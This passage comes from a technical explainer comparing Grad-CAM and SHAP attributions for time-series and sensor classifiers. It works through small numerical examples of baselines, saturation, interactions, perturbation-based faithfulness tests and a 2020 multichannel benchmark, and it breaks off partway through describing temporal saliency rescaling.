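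Cai proves that, before negative values are removed, the map based on a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's raw-score map and those of the other classes. The weights are products of class probabilities, so the map fades when the network is very confident. In one of Cai's examples, an image network gave a photograph of an axolotl a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and only the map based on the raw score highlighted the animal.

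### Positive and negative evidence

*TIMING* (2025), a paper on explaining time-series classifiers, separates signed methods such as SHAP from unsigned ones, which report only the size of a contribution. Grad-CAM fits neither group because it discards negative evidence. For the network with the negative weight, its map omits four readings that together lower the score by 4, more than the jolt raises it, so the map doesn't show why the score is below zero.

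Even the value of 2 at the jolt is the sum of 3 from the accelerometer and −1 from the gyroscope. Cai argues that removing negative values only after this addition is consistent with Shapley values, but also suggests that the map is a better explanation with them left in.

SHAP plots can also omit the signs. Summing the absolute values over the channels gives (1, 1, 4, 1) over time, while summing the signed values gives (−1, −1, 2, −1). With absolute values, the gyroscope outranks the accelerometer by 4 to 3. A study that compares Grad-CAM with "SHAP summed over channels" needs to state which sum it used.

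### Channels and moments

SHAP gives eight values for this window and Grad-CAM gives four. Comparing them requires adding up the SHAP values at each time step, which can hide large, opposite contributions from different channels. If the accelerometer contributed 5 and the gyroscope −5 at the same moment, both the Grad-CAM map and the summed SHAP curve would show zero.

The methods also differ in timing, because SHAP scores readings while Grad-CAM scores the positions where filters responded. Suppose the accelerometer filter averages three neighbouring readings, with zeros beyond the ends of the window. The jolt of 3 then produces the feature map (0, 1, 1, 1). Grad-CAM gives (2, 3, 3, 3), with no peak at the jolt. SHAP with a baseline of zeros still gives (2, 2, 5, 2), which has the same total of 11, because the jolt's reading caused all three responses. The difference in timing grows with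 the receptive field.

### Local slope and finite change

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing whole readings. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Future capital is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts invested, $100,000 and $1,000. The slope for the second investment is almost ten times as large, so an extra dollar adds more there. But the first investment contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

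Grad-CAM multiplies the local slope by the whole activation, which assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero. This assumption fails for a saturated unit, one whose output has stopped rising. Suppose the gyroscope total is 8 but the network caps it at 5, so the score is 3 + 5 = 8. Because the total is well above the cap, a slight change in rotation has no effect on the score, and the gradients for the gyroscope map are zero. Grad-CAM gives (0, 0, 3, 0). SHAP with a baseline of zeros divides the 5 equally among the gyroscope readings and gives (1.25, 1.25, 4.25, 1.25). Without any rotation the score would fall from 8 to 3, so the Grad-CAM map omits the input responsible for most of the score.

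Smooth functions saturate too. In Sarpong and Commey's example, $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034. The slope times the input therefore accounts for only about 3% of the rise. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a paper on applying such methods to time series, lists saturation among the weaknesses of plain gradient maps.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which avoids the problem by averaging the slope along the path from the baseline to the reading. For the capped gyroscope, the slope is 1 over the first five-eighths of the path and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.625. Multiplying this by the reading of 2 gives 1.25, the same as the SHAP value.

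Saturation distorts a Grad-CAM map when one part of the evidence saturates more than another. If the whole score levels off smoothly instead, all the gradients shrink by the same factor, and scaling the map to a maximum of 1 cancels that factor.

### Interactions

Tempel and colleagues found that the two methods ranked body joints differently. They suggest one reason is that SHAP accounts for interactions between inputs, while Grad-CAM does not do so explicitly. Grad-CAM does reflect context, because gradients depend on the other activations, but it captures each interaction only at the current window, with no inputs removed.

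Suppose the score is the product of the two activations at the third step, 3 × 2 = 6. Gates in recurrent networks and attention layers in transformers multiply signals in a similar way. Each activation times its gradient is 6, so HiResCAM counts the full product twice and gives the step 12, double the score. SHAP with a baseline of zeros splits the 6 equally between the two activations, as in the earlier product model. Grad-CAM gives (1.5, 1.5, 3, 1.5) because averaging the gradients also assigns credit to steps that had no effect.

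Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, corrects the double counting by including the curvature of the score as well as its slope. In the product example, the version that does not average the gradients gives exactly 6. On 50,000 photographs, however, ShapleyCAM's combined quality score for the ResNet-18 network was 77.22 out of 100, only slightly above Grad-CAM's 77.10. Cai took the maps from the layer just before global average pooling. Only a linear layer follows the pooling in that network, so the raw score has no curvature with respect to the mapped layer, and the experiment provides little evidence about networks with more complex final layers.

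### Scaling the inputs

Engineers usually standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the program subtracts the usual gyroscope reading of 2 and the network's first layer adds it back, the network's predictions and feature maps stay the same, so Grad-CAM still gives (2, 2, 5, 2). But a baseline of zeros now represents the usual rotation, so SHAP gives 3 to the jolt and nothing to the gyroscope. Two studies that both report a baseline of zeros may therefore be comparing their recordings with different sensor readings.

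Changing a sensor's units does not by itself change either explanation. Converting the gyroscope from radians to degrees multiplies its readings by 57.3, and a network whose weights on those readings are 57.3 times smaller produces the same activations. Grad-CAM then stays the same, and so does SHAP if the baseline is also converted. But rescaling the data before training can lead to a different network, and both explanations may then change.

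### When the two methods coincide

Grad-CAM and SHAP values summed over channels are identical under these conditions:

- Both methods explain the same raw score.
- Each activation depends on readings from a single time step.
- The score is a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps, plus a constant.
- SHAP uses a single baseline that makes every feature map zero.
- Both results keep their negative values.

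The score is then a sum of terms, one for each time step, and each term depends only on the readings at that step. By the efficiency axiom, the SHAP values at a step must add up to that step's term, which is also its Grad-CAM value. This holds whether or not the filters combine the channels linearly.

Most neural networks for sensor data fail the second condition because their filters span several time steps. Ancona and colleagues proved that several other gradient-based methods give identical results for linear models, but they excluded Grad-CAM from their analysis because Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks. Their intuitive explanation for why methods diverge on other models is that a single score per input cannot fully describe non-linear interactions, so each method can capture only part of what the network does.

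### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement. Nearly all of them, 24, considered the raw values from different methods not directly comparable. They looked instead at which inputs came top, in what order and with what signs. The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the overlap between the $k$ highest-ranked inputs of explanations $a$ and $b$:

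$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(a) \cap \text{top}_k(b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only shared inputs that hold the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts only shared inputs with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same position and sign. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement cover any chosen set of inputs. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the proportion of input pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

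The table shows two of these measures for the example window, along with cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two maps regardless of their overall magnitude. Sign agreement covers all four time steps and counts zero as a separate sign.

| Source of the difference | Grad-CAM | SHAP, summed | Rank correlation | Sign agreement | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual window as baseline | (2, 2, 5, 2) | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
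| Negative gyroscope weight | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (−1, −1, 2, −1) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Three-step filter | (2, 3, 3, 3) | (2, 2, 5, 2) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Rank correlation is perfect in the first two rows, even though the maps differ in whether they show rotation as mattering at all or as counting against the class. In the last row, rank correlation is low but cosine similarity is at its highest. A study that reports only one measure can therefore make the same two methods appear to agree or disagree, depending on which measure it uses.

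Comparing rankings also requires a rule for ties. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) gives tied items the average of the ranks they occupy, and the rank correlations above use the same rule. If a program breaks ties by position instead, the overlap between the top two steps in the last row is 0.5 when earlier steps are ranked first and 1 when later steps are.

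Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six methods, including Kernel SHAP, on tables, text and images. They did not test Grad-CAM or sensor data. For a recurrent network that classified news, Kernel SHAP's rank correlation with the other methods was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between Kernel SHAP and LIME, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between two gradient methods that scored single pixels. The two pairs differ in method as well as in unit, but the gap suggests that methods can agree on a few segments and still disagree on 768 readings.

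Overlap scores also depend on the number of inputs. One of the tables had seven inputs, and any two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three, so feature agreement there could not fall below 0.6. Two random sets of ten readings from 768 would overlap by about 1% on average, so an overlap of 0.6 would be a strong result.

On time series too, two methods can agree more closely overall than on individual predictions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP on a neural network for sleep recordings. The two methods agreed closely on which channels mattered most overall, but they agreed relatively little on individual attributions for the pulse channel, even though it ranked high overall. Both methods compare the input with a reference, so they are more like each other than either is like Grad-CAM.

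### What a disagreement means

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share assumptions, such as the baseline and how they treat absent inputs. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing baselines and payoff functions, then measuring the approximation error, and reporting a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. Grad-CAM and SHAP rarely meet these conditions, but an engineer can bring them closer by using both to explain the raw score, keeping the negative values and grouping the readings into time segments.

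Two different maps can both be correct. In the original example, (2, 2, 5, 2) shows what made up the score, and (0, 0, 3, 0) shows what set this window apart from a normal one. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes necessary inputs from sufficient ones. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is either a jolt or a fast rotation, and both occur. Neither is necessary, because the alarm would still sound without it, but each is sufficient. A method that scores inputs by removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero, while a method that adds each one alone to an empty window gives both full credit.

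Both maps can also be wrong. Averaging the gradients can move a Grad-CAM peak to a moment that had no effect on the prediction, and SHAP may rely on the network's response to unrealistic mixtures of two recordings. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that some methods designed for time series also fail when a signal is correlated with its own past, because they cannot separate a reading's direct effect from its effect through later readings.

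For the same reason, agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that their explanation is right. Grad-CAM and SHAP with a baseline of zeros agree perfectly on the original window, but only because both compare it with zero. Both would mislead an engineer who wants to know what was unusual about the window, because they give 8 of the 11 points to a rotation that is always there.

Some apparent disagreements between studies come from differences between the trained models rather than the choice of explanation method. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on simulated time series and compared how the models ranked features. A raw signal and its five-step moving average, which had a correlation of 0.996, swapped order in about half of the comparisons. Comparing Grad-CAM on one trained network with SHAP on another would mix this instability with the difference between the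 methods.

Practitioners seldom have a sound way to choose between conflicting explanations. Of the 14 practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' second study who had met disagreements in their work, 12 relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way of resolving them. When participants had to choose between two explanations, about a third of their reasons were that one matched their intuition better, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Only two of the 14 proposed measuring something such as fidelity. Even a measurement may not show which explanation is better, because *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found only a weak relation between perturbation scores and the known location of the evidence in simple synthetic signals.

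## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because the correct attribution for a trained network is unknown. Most alter the readings that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much the network's output changes. Others retrain the network on altered data, randomise its weights, or plant a signal at a known place in the window. Each test depends on an assumption that can fail, and the same attribution can score well on one test and badly on another.

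### Perturbation curves

The usual perturbation test divides the window into short regions and ranks them by average attribution. It replaces the highest-ranked region with neutral values, such as zeros, runs the network again and records the probability of the class originally predicted. It then replaces the second region as well, and so on. The perturbation curve plots these probabilities against the number of regions replaced. A steep early fall, which makes the area under the curve small, suggests that the attribution found readings the network relied on.

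Suppose a window has four regions and the network gives walking a probability of 0.9. Replacing the region the map ranks highest lowers the probability to 0.4, and replacing the second as well lowers it to 0.2. The drop could mean that the map found regions that matter to the network, but the new values might also confuse the network wherever the program inserts them. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) shows a case in which the probability fell from 1 to 0 within two replacements, whether or not the replaced regions mattered.

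A second curve guards against this. The program returns to the original window and replaces the lowest-ranked regions first. If the probability is then 0.9 after one replacement and 0.85 after two, the gaps between the curves are 0.5 and 0.65. Their average, 0.575, is the degradation score:

$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[p_{\text{low}}(i) - p_{\text{high}}(i)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}(i)$ and $p_{\text{high}}(i)$ are the probabilities after $i$ replacements from the bottom and the top of the ranking, and $m$ is the total number of replacements. A negative score means that the ranking is reversed. If the new values disrupt the network whichever end of the ranking they replace, both curves fall sharply and the score is close to 0.

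Šimić and colleagues give early gaps more weight, so that in a run of 20 replacements the first gap counts fully and the tenth is multiplied by 0.17. They also measure consistency, which is 0.6 if the weighted score is positive for 80% of the windows and negative for 20%. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of the average weighted score and the consistency, or zero if the signs conflict. For example, an average weighted score of 0.1 and a consistency of 0.6 give 0.17. Because of the absolute values, a method that consistently ranks readings backwards scores as well as one that ranks them correctly. Šimić and colleagues point out that users can reverse such a map, but users can't tell from the combined score alone when to do so.

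For signed attributions, the result also depends on how the program ranks negative values. Suppose three regions contribute 3, 1 and −4 to a score of 0. If the program ranks by signed value, it removes the region worth 3 first and the score falls to −3. If it ranks by absolute value, it removes the region worth −4 first and the score rises to 4. The same correct SHAP values therefore look good under the first rule and bad under the second. Papadeas and colleagues used one test that ignores negative values and another that ranks by absolute value. Grad-CAM has no negative values to rank because it sets them to zero, but the regions set to zero are tied, so their order is arbitrary.

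The two methods are also hard to compare because Grad-CAM does not score channels separately. Replacing one time step on the wrist device changes six readings, whereas SHAP can single out one. A fair test has to replace the same number of readings for both methods, for example by first adding up the SHAP values over the channels. The ranking also depends on the size of the replaced regions. When Šimić and colleagues enlarged them from 2.5% to 10% of the recording, Grad-CAM rose to first place for convolutional networks, probably because its blurry maps suit large regions.

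### How the replacement value can decide the result

Replacing a reading deletes information, but it can also create an event that was not in the recording. For example, a raw accelerometer axis may read a steady 9.8 because of gravity. A filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, which responds to rising signals, then has an activation of 0 throughout. If the program replaces one reading with zero, the activation at the next position becomes 9.8, because the signal appears to jump back up. The altered window is off-distribution, and the change in the output may have little to do with the removed reading.

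Replacing a stretch of the signal with random noise removes the original pattern but adds rapid fluctuations. Copying in a neighbouring stretch keeps the signal realistic, but if the person is walking, the copy may contain the same rhythm, so almost no evidence is removed. Smoothing leaves slow trends in place.

Šimić and colleagues compared 23 replacement methods on five public single-channel datasets. For each dataset, they trained 30 networks of each of five designs and kept the five that classified the test data best. They tested up to 12 attribution methods on these networks, including random scores as a control. The table shows results for one convolutional network, a ResNet trained on FordA, a dataset of engine recordings. Each figure is the highest combined score that any attribution method reached.

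| What replaces the region | Highest combined score |
|---|---|
| The reading just before it, repeated | 0.45 |
| A straight line between its neighbours | 0.43 |
| Zeros | 0.40 |
| A copy of the stretch to its left | 0.39 |
| A blurred version of the signal | 0.38 |
| Random noise between −1 and 1 | 0.23 |
| An extreme negative value | 0.00 |

Every attribution method would seem worthless if judged by the last row alone. No replacement was best everywhere. In a dataset for detecting anomalies, drastic replacements worked best on average. In a dataset of fetal heart recordings, replacing a stretch with a copy of the one to its left worked best with ResNet and zeros worked best with Inception, another convolutional design, although both networks were about 95% accurate. An engineer therefore cannot choose the replacement from the data alone, because the right choice also depends on what the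 network learned to use.

Šimić and colleagues recommend zeros, the mean of the recording, and a Laplace filter as default replacements. The filter replaces each reading with a measure of how sharply the signal bends there. Zeros and the mean gave identical scores in their published tables. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, explain that the two are the same because recordings in this archive have a mean of zero.

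To limit the effect of a badly chosen replacement value, Šimić and colleagues average the rankings from several values, weighting each by the square of the highest combined score obtained with it. This gives little influence to values that break the network, but it is partly circular, because a high score may mean only that a value suits one of the attribution methods being compared, rather than the network.

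### When the test and SHAP share a baseline

Replacing readings with SHAP's own baseline values can favor SHAP in a test, because its rankings depend on that baseline. Suppose the score is $x_1 + x_2$ and the readings are 5 and 3. With a baseline of zeros, the SHAP values are 5 and 3, so $x_1$ ranks first. If the baseline is instead the usual readings, 4 and 0, the SHAP values are 1 and 3, so $x_2$ ranks first.

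| Replacement used by the test | Score after replacing $x_1$ | Score after replacing $x_2$ | Baseline whose ranking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 5 | Zeros |
| Usual readings | 7 | 5 | Usual readings |

For a linear model, the SHAP value of a reading equals the drop in the model's score when the test replaces that reading with the baseline value. Replacing readings in order of SHAP value, highest first, therefore lowers the score as fast as possible. In a neural network, interactions between readings make this match less exact, but SHAP still computes its values from the kind of altered windows that the test uses. Grad-CAM doesn't run the network on altered windows, so it lacks this advantage. If SHAP beats Grad-CAM in a test that uses SHAP's baseline, part of the difference may come from the test.

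The results of Papadeas and colleagues partly fit this account. For the convolutional network on star recordings, SHAP with a background of zeros scored better when the test inserted the overall mean, and SHAP with the average window scored better when it inserted a local mean. In *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, local replacements use only the values at the same time step. If Papadeas and colleagues define the local mean in the same way, it matches the average window. They found the same pattern for another classifier on the weightlifting data, but there the average window also scored better with one type of random noise. That noise matches neither background, so a shared baseline cannot explain all the results.

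The same concern applies to feature ablation, which ranked first overall in the experiments of Šimić and colleagues. It replaces readings with a fixed value, zero by default in the software they used, and records how the output changes, which is close to the perturbation test itself. Kernel SHAP shared the baseline but came near the bottom, probably because the software's default settings left its estimates noisy. Rankings can also reverse between studies. Grad-CAM came close behind feature ablation for these convolutional networks but did much worse than DeepSHAP in the ECG test of Arends and colleagues.

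### Retraining the network

Training the network on altered windows is one way to avoid off-distribution inputs. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed for images in 2019, replaces the highest-ranked inputs in every training and test example, trains a new network and measures how much accuracy falls.

ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new network after removing inputs, and that network may use different evidence from the original. Suppose two channels are exact copies and the original network uses only channel 1. An attribution that gives all the credit to channel 1 is correct. But after ROAR removes channel 1, the new network can use channel 2 and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution appears to fail the test. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection and concludes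 that ROAR reveals redundancy in the data instead of what the original network used.

Their alternative, published in a journal in 2023, was to train each network once, inserting a random amount of noise into every batch of training data. The later test inserts the same kind of noise, so the network has already seen similar windows. They applied this to convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks on synthetic data, ECGs and engine recordings. Four of the six attribution methods were SHAP estimators, and none was Grad-CAM. One of their two scores measures the effect of replacing the highest-ranked readings, and the other also takes account of the lowest-ranked ones.

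In later work, Šimić and colleagues object to this approach because an engineer who needs to explain an installed network usually cannot retrain it. Papadeas and colleagues left out the noise training because it reduced the accuracy of classifiers that are not neural networks, but the scores were less reliable without it. In one case, accuracy fell slightly as the program replaced more readings and then rose again, although the test requires it to fall.

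*Robust explainer recommendation* tests an attribution on models other than the one it explains. It alters the readings that the attribution highlights and records the loss of accuracy in a committee of independently trained "referee" classifiers. This shows whether the highlighted readings are informative in general, but it can penalise a faithful explanation if the network relies on something that the referees ignore.

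### Random weights and small changes

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in 2018. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the new saliency map with the original. In the original tests on images, Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Turbé and colleagues cite this work as evidence that some saliency methods produce maps that appeal to experts but do not depend on the model.

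Comparing maps from before and after a network's weights are randomised can mislead, because the input also shapes the maps. Suppose the readings are 0.1, 0.1, 3 and 0.1, the baseline is zero and the score is a weighted sum. With weights of 1, the SHAP values equal the readings. With random weights of 0.5, −1.2, −0.8 and 0.9, they are 0.05, −0.12, −2.4 and 0.09. If the program plots absolute values, the third reading dominates both maps, so the map seems insensitive to the weights even though the SHAP values are exact for both networks. Plotting signed values would show the change. Similarly, if only one feature map is active, randomising its output weight can only rescale the Grad-CAM map or make it blank.

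Šimić and colleagues used an untrained network to check their score, not the attribution methods. On engine recordings, when the test replaced each reading it removed with the preceding one, Grad-CAM's combined score was 0.31 for a trained ResNet and 0.0007 for an untrained one. They reason that explanations of an untrained network should be noise, but exact Shapley values describe an untrained network as correctly as a trained one. The score is probably near zero because replacing readings hardly changes the untrained network's output, so a low score does not always mean that the explanation is wrong.

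Stability tests add slight noise to a window, recompute the attribution and measure how much it changes. They assume that the network processes both windows in the same way. This assumption can fail near a threshold. If the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, raising $a$ from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the gradient from 0 to 1, so a faithful gradient map must change too. A map that always highlights the middle of the window is perfectly stable but doesn't explain what the network does. Šimić and colleagues therefore treat robustness and faithfulness as separate properties, and *Don't Get Me Wrong* proposes six metrics for attributions on time series.

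*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) examines whether noise changes faithfulness scores. It extends the work of Turbé and colleagues by testing the same six methods on clean synthetic data and at three noise levels. On a scaled score, Shapley value sampling averaged between 0.95 and 1.00 for the three types of network, while Kernel SHAP scored 0.00 for all of them. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so how faithful "SHAP" appears can depend on the estimator used. Some scores varied considerably between noise levels. GradientSHAP, for example, averaged 0.64 for the transformer, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

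### Scores that depend on the predicted class

A perturbation test can work for one class and fail for another. Suppose a fall detector classifies a flat signal as "no fall". In a window that contains a fall, replacing the jolt with zeros lowers the predicted probability of a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. In a quiet window, zeros only flatten the signal further, and the probability of "no fall" stays at 0.95 whichever readings are replaced. Every attribution for that window then gets a degradation score of about 0, whether it is right or wrong. If windows with falls score 0.6 and quiet windows score 0, the average is 0.3 for a balanced test set and 0.03 if 5% of the windows contain falls.

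Baer and colleagues measured this effect on four public datasets with two convolutional designs and five attribution methods, including GradientSHAP. They sampled 300 recordings per class and subtracted a penalty from the average degradation score. For two classes with average scores $a$ and $b$, the penalty is $|a-b|/2$. If the classes are equally large, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2} = \min(a, b)$$

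which is the score of the worse class.

For one network on the FordA engine recordings, with zeros as replacement values, GradientSHAP had an average score of 0.149 and an adjusted score of 0.000, so one class scored about 0.30 and the other about 0. Feature occlusion, a method similar to feature ablation, had a wider gap, with class scores of about 0.41 and 0. The replacement values with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes.

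Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate particular replacement values with one class. Their tests with constant values fit this explanation. On FordB, a second set of engine recordings, the adjusted score for feature occlusion was −0.076 when the replacement value was −1, 0.015 when it was 0, and 0.039 when it was 0.5. The effect may also explain an older result they cite. Schlegel and Keim tried 16 replacement strategies in 2023 and, on most datasets, changed the predicted class of no more than about 60% of the recordings.

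Faithfulness scores can also differ between classes because the evidence itself differs. Šimić and colleagues obtained higher scores for engine recordings with a fault symptom than for those without, and suggest that the network needs fewer readings to detect a symptom. A gap between classes therefore doesn't prove that the test is at fault, but averaging the scores across classes can mislead by hiding the gap. Scores can be reported separately for each class without running the network again.

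### Overlap with a planted signal

Synthetic data avoid the problem of replacement values because the researcher knows which readings distinguish the classes. The datasets in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), for example, contain a block of readings raised by a constant in one class and lowered in the other. Precision is the proportion of highlighted readings that lie in the block, and recall is the proportion of the block that the map highlights.

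The test assumes that the network uses the whole planted region and nothing else. Turbé and colleagues reject this assumption, because a network may need only part of the signal or may find evidence outside it. They also object that a network can recognise a constant shift without learning how the signal changes over time. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* supports this objection. It reports that a simple linear classifier achieved perfect accuracy on three common synthetic datasets, and it recommends against using them. Turbé and colleagues designed their own synthetic data so that a network has to learn patterns over time and combine at least two channels.

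*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* compared perturbation scores with how well attributions overlapped a planted pattern in eight synthetic datasets. Each recording had 150 time steps of noise and one planted pattern: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. Both classes contained the same type of pattern, but in one class it was twice as strong or twice as long. Overlap was better for the stronger or longer pattern in seven datasets, while perturbation scores were better for the weaker or shorter pattern in six. The correlation between the two scores, computed separately for each class of each dataset, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

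When evidence is redundant, a test that measures overlap with a planted signal can conflict with one that replaces the marked readings. Suppose the planted signal is four readings of 2 in a window of zeros, and the network's score is the largest reading. A map that marks all four readings overlaps perfectly with the signal, but the score stays at 2 until all four are replaced.

A network may instead respond to the start of the pattern, scoring a series by its largest rise between neighbouring readings. A faithful map then marks only the start and misses most of the planted region. Replacing the first reading of 2 with zero doesn't lower the network's score, because the rise occurs one step later. The map therefore does badly on both tests even though it is right about the network. Something similar may have happened with the level shifts in the synthetic study, where both scores were low.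 The researchers suggest that the attributions concentrated on the points where the level changed.

Shortcuts cause the opposite conflict. In the loose-strap example, a faithful map marks the constant offset and may do well on a perturbation test, but it does not overlap the footfalls that a designer would call the correct answer. Overlap only shows whether a map finds the evidence the designer planted. Perturbation is more relevant to faithfulness because it shows whether the network responds when the marked readings change, provided that the replacement values did not cause the response themselves.

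### Whether people benefit from more faithful maps

Researchers usually treat a higher faithfulness score as an improvement for users. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 participants. Each participant saw line graphs with a heat map and predicted whether a simulated classifier would choose class A or B. They completed 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it.

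The researchers built synthetic signals with 200 time steps of random drift, each containing a 30-step peak for class A or a 30-step valley for class B. The drift produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heat map to find the right place. They then had to work out the class from the signal. Each participant saw maps of only one quality, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region on the true pattern. The maps looked equally sharp and noisy in all four groups.

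| Correctness of the maps | Average accuracy | Difference from 100%, in percentage points (95% interval) | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the results rule out a further loss of ten points or more between 70% and 55%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. The data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of nearly 15 points, so they do not show that small errors are harmless.

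Moving a 30-step highlight by four or five steps leaves about 85% of it in place. An error of that size is realistic for Grad-CAM. In the wrist-device network described earlier, neighbouring positions in the last feature map are four readings apart, so a shift of one position would have a similar effect on a 30-reading event.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test trials correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When the maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the trials correctly. Fewer people could therefore use the less correct maps at all. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could name the peaks and valleys that determined the class.

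So a small lead in a faithfulness score is weak evidence that one method will help users more than another. The study defined correctness as overlap with a known pattern, which can disagree with perturbation scores, so its results do not provide a threshold for those scores. It also used a simulated classifier with a simple rule. Every group had a heat map, so the study cannot show whether a poor map is worse than none.

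Developers also cannot rely on users to notice a poor map. Participants in the 70% and 55% groups made predictions that were close to guessing, yet 40% and 37% of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among participants with fully correct maps, 59% agreed.

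## How attribution maps fail on multichannel signals

Attribution maps of multichannel signals often mark the right moment but the wrong channels. Researchers have also found maps that fade for early readings, change when the window moves, or show little because the evidence is a frequency. A map can look poor even when the method is sound, because the network may actually use the readings that the map marks.

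### The 2020 benchmark

Much of the evidence about channels comes from *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). The researchers generated 70 datasets from seven kinds of random process, such as Gaussian noise and noisy sine waves. Each window had 2,500 readings, from 50 channels over 50 time steps. In most datasets, the researchers added 1 to a known block of readings for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block was a large box covering more than 35% of the readings, a small box covering less than 10%, a few time steps across most channels, or a few channels across most time steps. In some datasets it moved from window to window, and in others its position determined the class. The researchers also treated images of handwritten digits as signals with 28 time steps and 28 channels.

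They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a temporal convolutional network (a one-dimensional design for long sequences) and a transformer, and reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%. They compared ten attribution methods against random scores. Grad-CAM was not among the ten, but DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling were, so the failures extend beyond plain gradients.

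For each map, the program masked the highest-ranked readings by replacing them with fresh draws from the process that generated the background, which avoided off-distribution inputs. It masked enough readings to account for 10% of the total attribution, then 20%, and so on. The researchers recorded the network's accuracy at each stage, along with the map's precision and recall, both weighted by attribution size.

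Most methods found the informative time steps but marked nearly every channel at those steps, so recall over the channels was very high and precision very low. The type of network affected the scores more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, masking the readings that any method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as masking readings at random. The methods with the steepest falls in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not indicate a correct map.

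The maps depended heavily on how the input was laid out. Those from a two-dimensional convolutional network, which treated the whole window as an image, separated the informative channels from the rest, but those from the temporal convolutional network did not. When the researchers rearranged the digits into a single channel of 784 time steps, the temporal network's maps became readable too. With two channels of 392 steps, they were already harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that maps fail when time and channels are mixed, but left the mechanism as an open question.

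One possible explanation is that the networks used the uninformative channels, which the task does not require them to ignore. Suppose the background is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the block contains 125 readings, 5% of the window. A network that adds up all 2,500 readings gets about 125 for one class and −125 for the other, with a standard deviation of 50. It classifies about 99% of the windows correctly, although 95% of the readings it adds are noise. A faithful gradient map of this network would mark every reading equally and have very low precision on the benchmark.

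The real networks had learned which time steps mattered, but they may have given weight to all the channels at those steps. The masking test can't rule this out, because replacing noise with fresh noise leaves the accuracy unchanged whether or not the network uses the noisy channels. This explanation would also fit the finding that architecture mattered more than method. The benchmark shows that the maps did not locate the planted evidence, as an engineer looking for a faulty sensor would need them to, but it does not show that all the maps misdescribed their networks.

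### Temporal saliency rescaling

The benchmark's researchers proposed a repair called temporal saliency rescaling, which works with any attribution method. It scores time steps and channels separately and then multiplies the scores:

1. Compute the ordinary map for the window.
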